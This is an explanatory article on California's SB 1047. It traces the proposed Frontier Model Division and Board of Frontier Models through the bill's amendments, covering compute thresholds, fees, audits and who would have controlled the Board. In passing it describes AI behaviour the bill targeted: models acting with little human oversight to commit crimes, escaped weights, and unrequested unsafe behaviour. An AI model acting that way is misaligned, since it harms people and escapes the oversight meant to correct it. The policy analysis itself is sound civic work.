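# California's proposed Frontier Model Division and Board of Frontier Models

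## What was SB 1047, and which state bodies were involved?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill to regulate the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models, which the industry calls frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it on February 7, 2024. His version would have created the Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. In June an Assembly committee moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models above it. In August the Assembly deleted the Division and kept the Board, which had nine members in the final text and would have approved rules written by the Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so neither body was created. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that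 divided a smaller set of tasks among existing state offices.

### What the bill regulated

Senator Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as a set of safety standards for developers of the largest AI systems, with no duties for startups that built less powerful ones. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models," which it defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

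These thresholds were high for 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the definition. The $100 million minimum was added in the spring. Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost threshold and also covered models that could match the performance of one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

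Under the final version of the bill, a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year from 2027. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have moved only with inflation or through new legislation. Whoever revised the computing thresholds would therefore have decided which models above the cost threshold the law covered.

The bill's duties on developers all referred to "critical harms." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as any other harm of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could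 reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol as written. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Under the final text, developers would send these reports and statements to the Attorney General, but until August the bill had directed them to the Division.

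The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 through lawsuits, and no state office would have licensed models or approved their release. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had only failed to publish its protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance but could not have collected these penalties.

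### The state offices and who controls them

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is a cabinet-level agency that oversees mostly administrative California departments, including the Department of Technology, the Department of Tax and Fee Administration and the Office of Data and Innovation, under section 12803.2 of the California Government Code. The Governor appoints its secretary, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the Governor can dismiss the secretary at any time under section 12801. The secretary approves each department's proposed budget under section 12800. An office inside GovOps therefore has a superior who answers to the Governor and reviews its budget request before the Legislature sees it. The secretary is Nick Maduros, according to the California Governor's Office.

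The Department of Technology (CDT) sits within GovOps, but the Governor also appoints its director, who needs Senate confirmation and serves at the Governor's pleasure, under section 11545 of the 2024 California Code. The department manages the state's own computers. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), listed the director's duties as advising the Governor on information technology, setting standards for state systems and cutting waste in their operation. None of these duties involves regulating private companies. The present director, Chris Given, was deputy secretary for technology and innovation at GovOps before taking the post, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.29.2026* (2026).

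The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is closer still to the Governor because it is part of the Governor's own office under section 8585 of the Government Code. Its director coordinates disaster response, emergency planning and homeland security. The same kind of appointment applies under section 8585.1, with the Governor choosing the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and able to dismiss them. Newsom appointed Caroline Thomas Jacobs, who had earlier worked at the office for five years, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom announces appointments 3.3.2026* (2026). The final SB 1047 gave Cal OES no task, but SB 53 made it the recipient of AI incident reports.

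The Labor Commissioner heads the Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, which enforces the state's wage and workplace laws. The Governor also appoints the commissioner, subject to Senate confirmation, under section 1322 of the Government Code. SB 1047 let employees of AI companies take safety concerns to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General and barred employers from punishing them for doing so. The July version also let the Labor Commissioner sue, but the August amendments removed that power, according to successive digests of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 1047*.

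California's voters elect the Attorney General, who runs the state's Department of Justice. The California Governor's Office's chart of the executive branch, *California State Government* (2025), lists the Attorney General with the Treasurer, the Controller and the other statewide elected officers. The Governor cannot dismiss any of them and can appoint one only when an office falls vacant mid-term, subject to confirmation by the Legislature.

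Xavier Becerra won the governorship in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Becerra prepares to take office as California governor, with budget challenges looming* (2026). Once in office, he can replace the heads of GovOps, CDT and Cal OES, but not Attorney General Rob Bonta, who won a second term in the same election, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*. Senate confirmation limits whom a governor can appoint, but it does not stop a governor from removing someone.

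### How the bill moved through the Legislature

A California bill starts in its author's house, which for SB 1047 was the Senate. The Rules Committee assigns it to one or more policy committees, which examine its substance and can demand amendments in exchange for their votes. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes next to the Appropriations Committee. Bills above a set cost go onto that committee's "suspense file," and the committee later decides the whole file at a single hearing. It can pass a bill, pass it with amendments or hold it, and a bill that it holds normally dies without a floor vote. SB 1047 went through this process in each house and was amended both times. The amendments made in the Assembly committee removed the Division.

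After Appropriations, the full house votes, and a bill like this one needs a majority of all members: 21 of 40 senators, then 41 of 80 Assembly members. The second house repeats the committee stages. If it changes the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had received enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the Legislature did not override the veto.

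The dates and votes below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Lawmakers amended the bill ten times, and the amended text often appeared a few days after the committee vote that produced it, so one change can have two dates. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, confirms that the version the Senate passed in May still placed the Division inside CDT.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote | New oversight body in the text |
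|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | – | Division in CDT |
| March 20 | Author's amendments | – | Division in CDT |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee (new text April 8) | 9–0 | Division in CDT |
| April 16 | Author's amendments | – | Division in CDT |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | Division in CDT |
| April 30 | Author's amendments | – | Division in CDT |
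| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file | – | Division in CDT |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments | 5–0 | Division in CDT |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 | Division in CDT |
| June 5 | Author's amendments in the Assembly | – | Division in CDT |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (new text June 20) | 8–0 | Division in GovOps, under a five-member Board |
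| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee (new text July 3) | 9–1 | Division in GovOps, under the Board |
| August 7 | Assembly Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file | – | Division in GovOps, under the Board |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments (new text August 19) | 11–3 | Board in GovOps, no Division |
| August 22 | Amendments on the Assembly floor | – | Board in GovOps, no Division |
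| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 | Nine-member Board in GovOps |
| August 29 | Senate concurrence | 30–9 | Nine-member Board in GovOps |
| September 9 | The bill goes to the governor | – | Nine-member Board in GovOps |
| September 29 | Newsom's veto | – | None created |

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though amendments in between had removed the Division and the fees that would have funded it.

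### What a public body needs in order to work

A state needs more than a name in a statute to have a working regulator. The body's legal existence, leadership, rulemaking power, money and staff, and enforcement power all matter. A body can have some of these without the others, and the texts of SB 1047 contain examples of most combinations.

A body legally exists when a law creating it is in effect. SB 1047 would have established the Board outright. It would also have set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but that section would have taken effect only if a later budget funded it. If Newsom had signed the bill, the section could have been in the Government Code for years without the group legally existing.

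The final text of SB 1047 allowed the Governor to appoint an executive officer to run the Board's affairs but did not require it, so a governor with little interest in the Board could have left it without an administrative head. Board members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

Regulations bind companies, while guidance is only advice unless a statute makes it mandatory. Wiener's first version of the bill required developers to implement the Division's guidance if their models had not qualified as safe. The final bill required developers only to "consider" guidance from GovOps. It kept binding regulations for two subjects, the computing thresholds and the conduct of audits, and required the Board to approve both the regulations and the guidance.

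The February version let the Division charge fees and deposit them in its own fund, but the Division could spend that money only when the Legislature appropriated it. The final bill contained no fees and no appropriation for the Board.

Enforcement power is the ability to make a company comply by fining it or taking it to court. The Division could have reported possible violations to the Attorney General, but whether to sue would have been up to the Attorney General, an elected official who did not answer to the Division, the Board or the Governor.

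## What would the Frontier Model Division have done?

Under Senator Wiener's first version of SB 1047, the Division would mainly have collected safety paperwork from developers of covered models and written guidance that those developers had to follow. The bill's text of February 7, 2024 would have added section 11547.6 to the Government Code, creating the Division, giving it twelve duties and setting up a fund for its fees. The section specified no director, staff size or technical qualifications. The state Senate Judiciary Committee, which reviewed the bill in April, described the Division as the central government body for overseeing frontier AI development in California.

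### The twelve duties

The Division would have reviewed the certifications of compliance that some developers would have had to file each year, and published a summary of its findings. It would also have published anonymized versions of developers' safety incident reports. It would have had to monitor both the safety risks of AI models and the market for them. It would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations of any part of the bill, including a rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform price lists. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the pricing rules to the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favor their own businesses.

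The Division's broadest duty would have been to write safety standards and guidance "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from covered models with hazardous capabilities. The February text defined a hazardous capability as one that made a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, significantly easier to cause than it would be without the model. The guidance could have included more specific versions of the duties the bill placed on developers. The Division would also have accredited outside organizations, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed its standards. The February text did not require developers to hire one, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later described the scheme as optional. The Division would also have had to organize confidential meetings, in compliance with antitrust law, where developers could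 compare their methods of managing risk.

The Division would have issued guidance on which kinds of AI incident were likely to justify a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when to declare a state of emergency. The Governor's existing emergency powers would have stayed the same.

A second committee would have worked on open-source AI models, which anyone can download, modify and pass on. It would have written guidelines for testing open-source models that had no hazardous capabilities, and advised the Division on tax credits for developers whose models the bill did not cover. The Division would also have had to give the Legislature technical advice on AI bills when lawmakers asked.

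The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capability, and proposed them to the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts. The Division would have had to consider five factors in its draft, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies and whether the developer had followed it. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that they could already sue under ordinary tort law. If the Judicial Council had adopted the instructions, the Division would have influenced how juries judged AI developers in cases where it had no other role.

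The remaining duty was to charge fees.

### How guidance would have bound developers

SB 1047 would have given the Division's guidance legal force by making it part of developers' duties. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The bill required the finding to leave a margin for safety and account for later modifications, such as further training or the removal of safeguards.

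In making this decision, the developer had to incorporate all "covered guidance," which included guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. It also included industry best practices, practices that academic and nonprofit experts generally recognized, and standards from other standard-setting organizations. A developer that could not make the determination had to implement all covered guidance before starting training.

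That developer also had to write a safety protocol that met any criteria in the Division's guidance for keeping a model with a hazardous capability safe. Suppose the guidance had called for two independent teams to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A protocol with only one team would then have violated the statute, and the Attorney General could have sued over it. The Division could therefore have added to developers' legal duties without adopting a regulation, though the developer could have argued in court that the criterion did not serve the bill's safety purpose.

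The Division could also have affected developers that did make a positive safety determination. A determination was unreasonable, and gave the developer no protection, if an error in it resulted from overlooking a "reasonably foreseeable" risk or weakness in testing. Under the California Legislature's February text, a risk or weakness was reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the Division, or the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a federal body within NIST) had identified it by the time the developer released the model. It was also reasonably foreseeable if an independent standard-setting or testing organization cited by the Division or the Institute had identified it by then.

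The last category mattered because a small office could have used it without doing much research. If the Division had cited a testing organization, the risks it identified would have counted as foreseeable for every developer of a covered model. A company that missed one of those published findings would have had trouble arguing that the problem was unforeseeable.

The Division would also have been able to choose the format and date of the annual certification, add to the information developers had to include in it, and decide how they reported safety incidents.

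### What the Division could not do

The Division could not license a model, approve its release, fine its developer, inspect a company, test a model itself or order a shutdown. It could demand existing records only from cloud companies, which had to keep information for seven years about customers that bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The Attorney General could demand these records too. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, recommended giving the Division more power over developers by having it either audit them or certify independent auditors they would have to use.

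Only the Attorney General could sue a developer under SB 1047. The February text required the Attorney General to do so ("shall commence a civil action") on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. A warning from the Division could have helped establish that cause, but the Attorney General would still have had to judge whether it was sufficient. By the end of April, Wiener had amended the bill to let the Attorney General decide whether to sue. The Software and Information Industry Association and other business groups noted the change in a joint letter (SIIA, 2024).

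A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The February text did not limit financial penalties in the same way, so a developer could have been penalized for failing to send the Division its protocol even if nobody had been hurt. The final version of the bill ruled that out.

### One training run from start to finish

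An invented company, Larkspur, plans to train a covered model in 2025 under the February text. It reviews the covered guidance and concludes that it cannot rule out hazardous capabilities in advance. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected most developers to reach this conclusion. Larkspur may still train the model, but first it has to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. If Larkspur could have ruled out hazardous capabilities, it would instead have sent the Division a certification under penalty of perjury explaining why.

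Training begins on March 3. The table follows Larkspur's filings from that point, with two possible outcomes after the final tests.

| Event at Larkspur | Filing and deadline | What the Division could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts on March 3 | A copy of the safety protocol, before training starts | Compare it with the guidance and advise the Attorney General of any violation |
| Larkspur changes the protocol on June 2 | The new version within 10 business days, by June 16 | Check the changes against the guidance |
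| At 9 a.m. on July 8, Larkspur learns that a contractor has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | An incident report within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on July 11 | Publish an anonymized report and advise the Attorney General of any violation |
| Outcome A: on September 15, tests of the finished model rule out hazardous capabilities, and Larkspur releases it on October 1 | A certification with the test methods and results, by October 31 | Look for known risks that Larkspur overlooked and advise the Attorney General |
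| Outcome B: the tests do not rule them out, and Larkspur releases the model with safeguards | A certification every year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, on a date that the Division sets | Review it, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General |

The bill required Larkspur to file within 90 days of making its positive safety determination, or by December 14, and within 30 days of releasing the model, or by October 31. The earlier deadline applied, so the Division could have received the test results a month after the public began using the model.

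Larkspur could also have begun training on the day it submitted its protocol, because the bill did not make it wait for a reply. It could not legally begin if there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm, but Larkspur would have been the first to judge that risk. If the Division had disagreed, it could have advised the Attorney General, who could have asked a court to intervene.

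Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, sustained unsafe behavior that no user had requested, unauthorized use of a hazardous capability, and critical failures of the controls that restricted access to such a capability. Even if these reports were published without names, a detailed account of a theft could have been enough to identify the company, because, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, only a handful of organizations could afford to train a covered model.

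In outcome B, the annual certification would have required more candor than the other filings. Larkspur would have had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and how serious they were, report its test results, and assess the risk that its own protocol was inadequate. If later tests had allowed Larkspur to make a positive safety determination, it would no longer have had to file these certifications.

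In March, Wiener amended the bill to add some protection for honest mistakes. A developer that had wrongly made a positive safety determination in good faith could stay in compliance if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

### The Programs Fund

Developers' fees were supposed to pay for the Division. The California Legislature's February text required the Division to charge enough to cover the reasonable cost of carrying out section 11547.6, and no more. The fees could include one for submitting a certification. Because of the limit, they could not pay for the Attorney General's lawsuits or for CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, which appeared in a separate section.

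The fees would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, but the Division could not have spent them on its own authority. The California Constitution allows money to leave the state treasury only through an appropriation made by law. A statute can provide a continuing appropriation, which lets an agency spend the money in a fund every year, but SB 1047 made this money available "only upon appropriation by the Legislature." Lawmakers could therefore have left the fees unspent, even though developers had paid them for the Division's work.

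The bill also provided no money for the Division's first months, when it would have needed staff to set fees and process certifications before it could collect much money. CDT would have had to find the money in its existing budget or ask lawmakers for more.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticized the fees in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, within days of the bill's introduction. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he argued that expert staff would be expensive and that the fees could become an implicit tax on AI. In a May issue, *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he predicted a staff in the dozens and filing fees of at least tens of thousands of dollars.

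His staffing estimate implies much higher fees. If the Division had employed 24 people at a cost of $200,000 each, it would have needed $4.8 million a year. Six developers sharing that cost equally would have paid $800,000 each. This is a large sum for paperwork but less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Ball also wrote that fines would help to fund the Division, but under the February text only fees would have gone into its fund.

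### The charge of open-ended power

Before the bill's first hearing, a coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the Division in a March 26 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (CalChamber, 2024). The coalition complained that the new regulator would have an "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and predicted that its standards would conflict with federal rules. It wanted California to wait until the U.S. AI Safety Institute had finished its own work.

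Critics had good reason to worry about conflicting instructions, because the February text required developers to follow every source of covered guidance and had no rule for cases in which two sources disagreed. Ball made this point in Hyperdimensional that month, asking sarcastically whether the sources would never contradict one another. In SIIA's May letter, the business groups proposed that standards from NIST and from international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization should prevail over the Division's. A June letter from opponents, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), objected to the expense of following several sets of guidance while also paying the Division's fees.

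In his May letter, Wiener wrote that detailed requirements in the bill could quickly go out of date, and that NIST was already developing standards that would make developers' obligations clearer. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that he had deliberately left the definition of covered guidance open because the field was still changing. The committee accepted his goal but found the language arguably too vague, and asked for concrete standards that both developers and prosecutors could use.

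The business groups also worried about the security of the filings, and argued in the SIIA letter that companies should keep sensitive documents themselves instead of sending them to the state. Section 11547.6 had no rules on how the Division should store what it received. This was a serious omission because a protocol had to describe the tests for hazardous capabilities in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Someone who stole the Division's files could have learned how several leading companies tested their models and what the tests might miss. But if companies had kept the documents, the Division would have had little to review, since it had no right to inspect them.

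Ball made a different argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in mid-2024. He accepted that the Division could not approve models and joked that its job was to put paperwork in a filing cabinet. He worried about what its employees would do if the catastrophes they were supposed to prevent did not happen. He argued that they would want to show their office was useful and would depend on politicians for their budget.

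He imagined parents using AI to teach their children at home while public schools lost students and staff. Teachers' unions and their allies in the Legislature would then ask the Division, as the state's experts on frontier models, to look for problems with the models the parents used. Its staff could reread the developers' certifications and decide that some of the safety claims were not reasonable. A warning letter or a lawsuit might follow, and lawmakers could reward the Division with more staff and wider powers. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly warned about regulators looking for new things to regulate, according to *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

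Some parts of this scenario were more plausible under the bill than others. Words such as "reasonably" gave officials room to reopen a question that a developer thought it had settled, and a company might have changed its product to avoid a dispute. But the Division could not have brought the lawsuit. The Attorney General would have had to show a violation of a law about mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and biased history lessons would not have violated it. The last step in Ball's story also required the Legislature to pass another law, which it could do whether or not the Division existed. One reader commented on the essay that without such an agency, lawmakers would respond to an AI scandal by passing a broader and worse law.

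Another commentary, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that opponents of open-source AI would lobby the regulator. It also objected to an unelected body charging developers fees. The commentary addressed the later version of the bill, which put a five-member board above the Division.

Wiener's main reply was that SB 1047 required no one to get permission. In his May letter, he said he had rejected proposals for a state license and for letting any member of the public sue a developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in June that the bill did not create a licensing system. This was a good answer to the claim that the Division would approve models, but it did not address the complaint about guidance, because a developer that needed no license could still have to meet criteria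 the Division had written.

The bill required developers to certify some filings under penalty of perjury, which also led to a dispute about criminal liability. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, and the startup investor Y Combinator later made a similar claim. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. Ball also argued in Hyperdimensional that the Division could shape perjury trials by writing the jury instructions, but the February text provided for such instructions only in lawsuits by injured individuals.

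The two legislative committees disagreed about another objection, CalChamber's argument that developers had to establish that a model was safe before training it but could not test it until afterward. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could make a positive safety determination. If they could not, they could still train the model with the required safeguards. Wiener later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption." In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted CalChamber's argument with approval and removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to adopt safeguards and assess the risks.

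The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested giving the Division and the Attorney General a larger role, possibly with mandatory audits, and building up the Division's resources. It was concerned that the state would receive companies' assurances without being able to check them. Critics were mostly worried about the guidance, and amendments brought the bill closer to their position. By early June, Wiener had limited covered guidance to industry best practices and guidance from NIST and the Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then deleted the definition of covered guidance, but gave the Division a new power to change the compute threshold.

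## Why was a board placed above the Division in June 2024?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put a board above the Division because its amendments also gave the Division two new powers. The Division would revise the compute thresholds from 2027 and accredit the auditors that every developer of a covered model had to use from 2028. In its analysis for a hearing on June 18, 2024, the committee reasoned that a single office would decide which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them, so the office needed supervision. Senator Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, and they entered the bill on June 20.

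### Mandatory audits

The committee made the bill's optional audits mandatory. Its amendments would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model after January 1, 2028 without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor.

This gave the Division more influence over releases than the committee acknowledged. No official would have licensed models, but a private auditor would have had to certify the developer's compliance, and the Division would have decided who could be an auditor and by what standards. The amendments also made no allowance for delay, so if the Division had accredited nobody by the start of 2028, no developer could legally have released a new covered model.

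### Why the committee wanted an adjustable threshold

Until June, the bill's performance test could have extended coverage to models trained with less computing power as technology improved. Wiener removed that test in the June 5 text, leaving a fixed number of operations and the minimum cost as the thresholds.

The committee thought the fixed number could prove too high or too low. It considered GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, unlikely to cause a critical harm. But it expected training data and model designs to improve, so that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. The European Union had already chosen 10^25 for a comparable threshold in its AI Act. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless, and in five years developers might be training models with a thousand times as much computing power. Filings about safe models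 would then have overwhelmed the Division.

The committee was more concerned about fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that level, the original developer was still responsible, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had trained it that much further.

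The committee supported this with a rough comparison. According to leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's documentation indicated that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data, while the fine-tuning threshold was nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. Because a change in behavior is far from a dangerous ability, the committee could not use these figures to set the threshold, but they gave it a reason to let the Division revise the number as evidence accumulated.

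### The limits on the Division's discretion

The Division's new thresholds for training and fine-tuning had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The Division also had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and advice from academics, companies, government bodies and the open-source community. If it missed the first deadline of January 1, 2027, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

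Most of these criteria left room for judgment, especially where experts disagreed. The $100 million minimum was a firmer limit. The law would not have covered a company that spent $60 million on computing power to train a new model, whatever number the Division chose. The committee acknowledged that dangerous models might one day cost less than the minimum to train.

However, the minimum did not protect every smaller company, because the fine-tuning threshold had no cost requirement of its own in June or July. If the Division had lowered that threshold far enough, a startup could have become a regulated developer by spending a modest sum to fine-tune a large open-source model. The committee's assurance that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train was therefore too broad. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

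CalChamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, objected at the hearing to the Division's new "expanded authority" over the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She also called the bill's thresholds arbitrary. Any number chosen in 2024 was bound to be somewhat arbitrary, though, and the committee addressed this by giving the Division the power to revise it.

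### The argument for a board

The committee argued that the Division would determine who was regulated, because it would set the thresholds, and how strictly the law applied, because it would accredit the auditors. With both powers, the Division could have extended the law to more companies or made compliance harder without a new vote in the Legislature. The committee concluded that this process required "transparency, accountability, and public participation." It hoped that a board with members from different backgrounds would provide these and keep the Division's work fair and unbiased.

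The claim about who was regulated is correct, within the limits on the thresholds. The claim about strictness needs some qualification, because only the Attorney General could sue a developer. But an accredited auditor could have delayed a release without a lawsuit by refusing a certificate. The committee therefore had good reason to worry about who controlled accreditation.

It is less clear that this Board would have solved the problem. The amendments placed the Division under the Board's "direct supervision" but did not say whether the Board had to approve new thresholds or accreditation standards, and they included no rules on voting, quorums or members' terms. A board tends to make decisions more public, because California's open-meeting law, the Bagley-Keene Act, generally requires state boards to deliberate in public, while the head of an office can decide in private. But the public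 would have learned little from the Board's meetings if the Division had made the important decisions itself. The committee knew that the design was unfinished, and Wiener agreed to keep working on the Board's structure and responsibilities.

Nobody mentioned the Board during the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on SB 1047. Members had little time to study the amendments, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologized for the short timeline. The vice chair, Joe Patterson, said he wanted to hear more from the people affected before taking a position. The committee passed the bill 8–0, with Patterson and the two other Republicans not voting, according to its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024).

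The members were more interested in whether the Division could do its job. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin liked the idea of the Division but said that people with the necessary technical expertise were very difficult to hire. She suggested giving it fewer duties or relying more on standards from NIST. Wiener answered that the state would have to pay competitive salaries. He considered the duties manageable, partly because the amendments no longer required developers to follow the Division's guidance, only to consider it.

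### Who would have controlled the Board

The Governor would have appointed three of the Board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one of the other two, for whom the bill set no qualifications.

The Governor's three appointees would have been a majority of the Board. The Senate could have rejected the Governor's nominees but could not have replaced them with its own. The Board's executive officer, who also needed Senate confirmation, would have served at the Governor's pleasure. So would the three appointed members, because the June amendments set no terms for them.

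Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which was critical of the bill, argued that the Legislature was the main threat to the Board's independence. Every member needed the Legislature's approval in some form, it argued, so a person or party that controlled the Legislature would control the Division and, indirectly, California's AI industry. This overstated the Legislature's power, since it could choose only two members and the Governor would have had the most influence. But Context Fund was right that elected politicians would have controlled every appointment and that the lack of fixed terms was a weakness.

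SB 1047 would have taken effect on January 1, 2025, but the Board would not have had members until January 1, 2026. During that year, the Division could have collected filings, written guidance and worked on accreditation standards without the Board's supervision.

### The industry seat

Reserving a seat for the AI industry was attractive because a few companies held much of the knowledge about training and testing the largest models, and Irwin's doubts about hiring suggested that the Division might not have enough of that knowledge itself. An industry member could have told the Board whether a proposed threshold made sense or an audit standard was practical.

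The board created a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Few companies could afford to train a covered model, so the board's industry member might well have worked for one of them, or for an investor or supplier. They could have argued for a threshold that exempted their own company's models or burdened a competitor. Because the board supervised the Division, they might also have seen rival developers' safety protocols, and the bill had no rule to prevent this.

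California's general conflict-of-interest law, the Political Reform Act, would have offered some protection by barring officials from decisions in which they have a financial interest. But it might have kept an employee of a leading developer out of the decisions where their knowledge was most useful. A retired engineer or someone from a smaller AI company would have had fewer conflicts, but the bill did not require the Governor to appoint someone like that.

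The bill guaranteed the industry one seat but did not limit it to one. This was a more important weakness than the guaranteed seat itself, because one industry member could not have outvoted the other four. A company that released open-source models could have supplied the open-source member, and the two legislative appointees could have had any background. The bill reserved no seat for a safety researcher, a consumer advocate or a representative of workers.

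Expertise was also available outside the companies. When Irwin asked at the hearing how long safety testing took, Wiener called on Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter estimated that testing for the hazards in the bill took less than ten weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars. A seat for an independent evaluator would have given the Board this expertise with less risk of capture. The industry seat was defensible as one of five, but it needed stricter rules on conflicts of interest and access to competitors' files.

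### The move out of the Department of Technology

The committee also moved the Division from CDT to GovOps, CDT's parent agency, and specified that the Board would be independent of CDT. The committee gave no separate reason for the move, but if the Division had stayed in CDT, its staff would have had to answer to both the Board and CDT's director.

The move would not have made the Division independent of the Governor, who appointed the secretary of GovOps as well as most of the Board. The amendments also left open whether the secretary could instruct the Board. CalCompute stayed with CDT for the time being, although Wiener had agreed to try to place it in California's university system.

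### What changed on July 3

The next amendments, made after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing, removed the Division's power to accredit auditors. Under the July 3 text, the Division would instead have issued guidance on best practices for audits. From 2028, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year but would no longer have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

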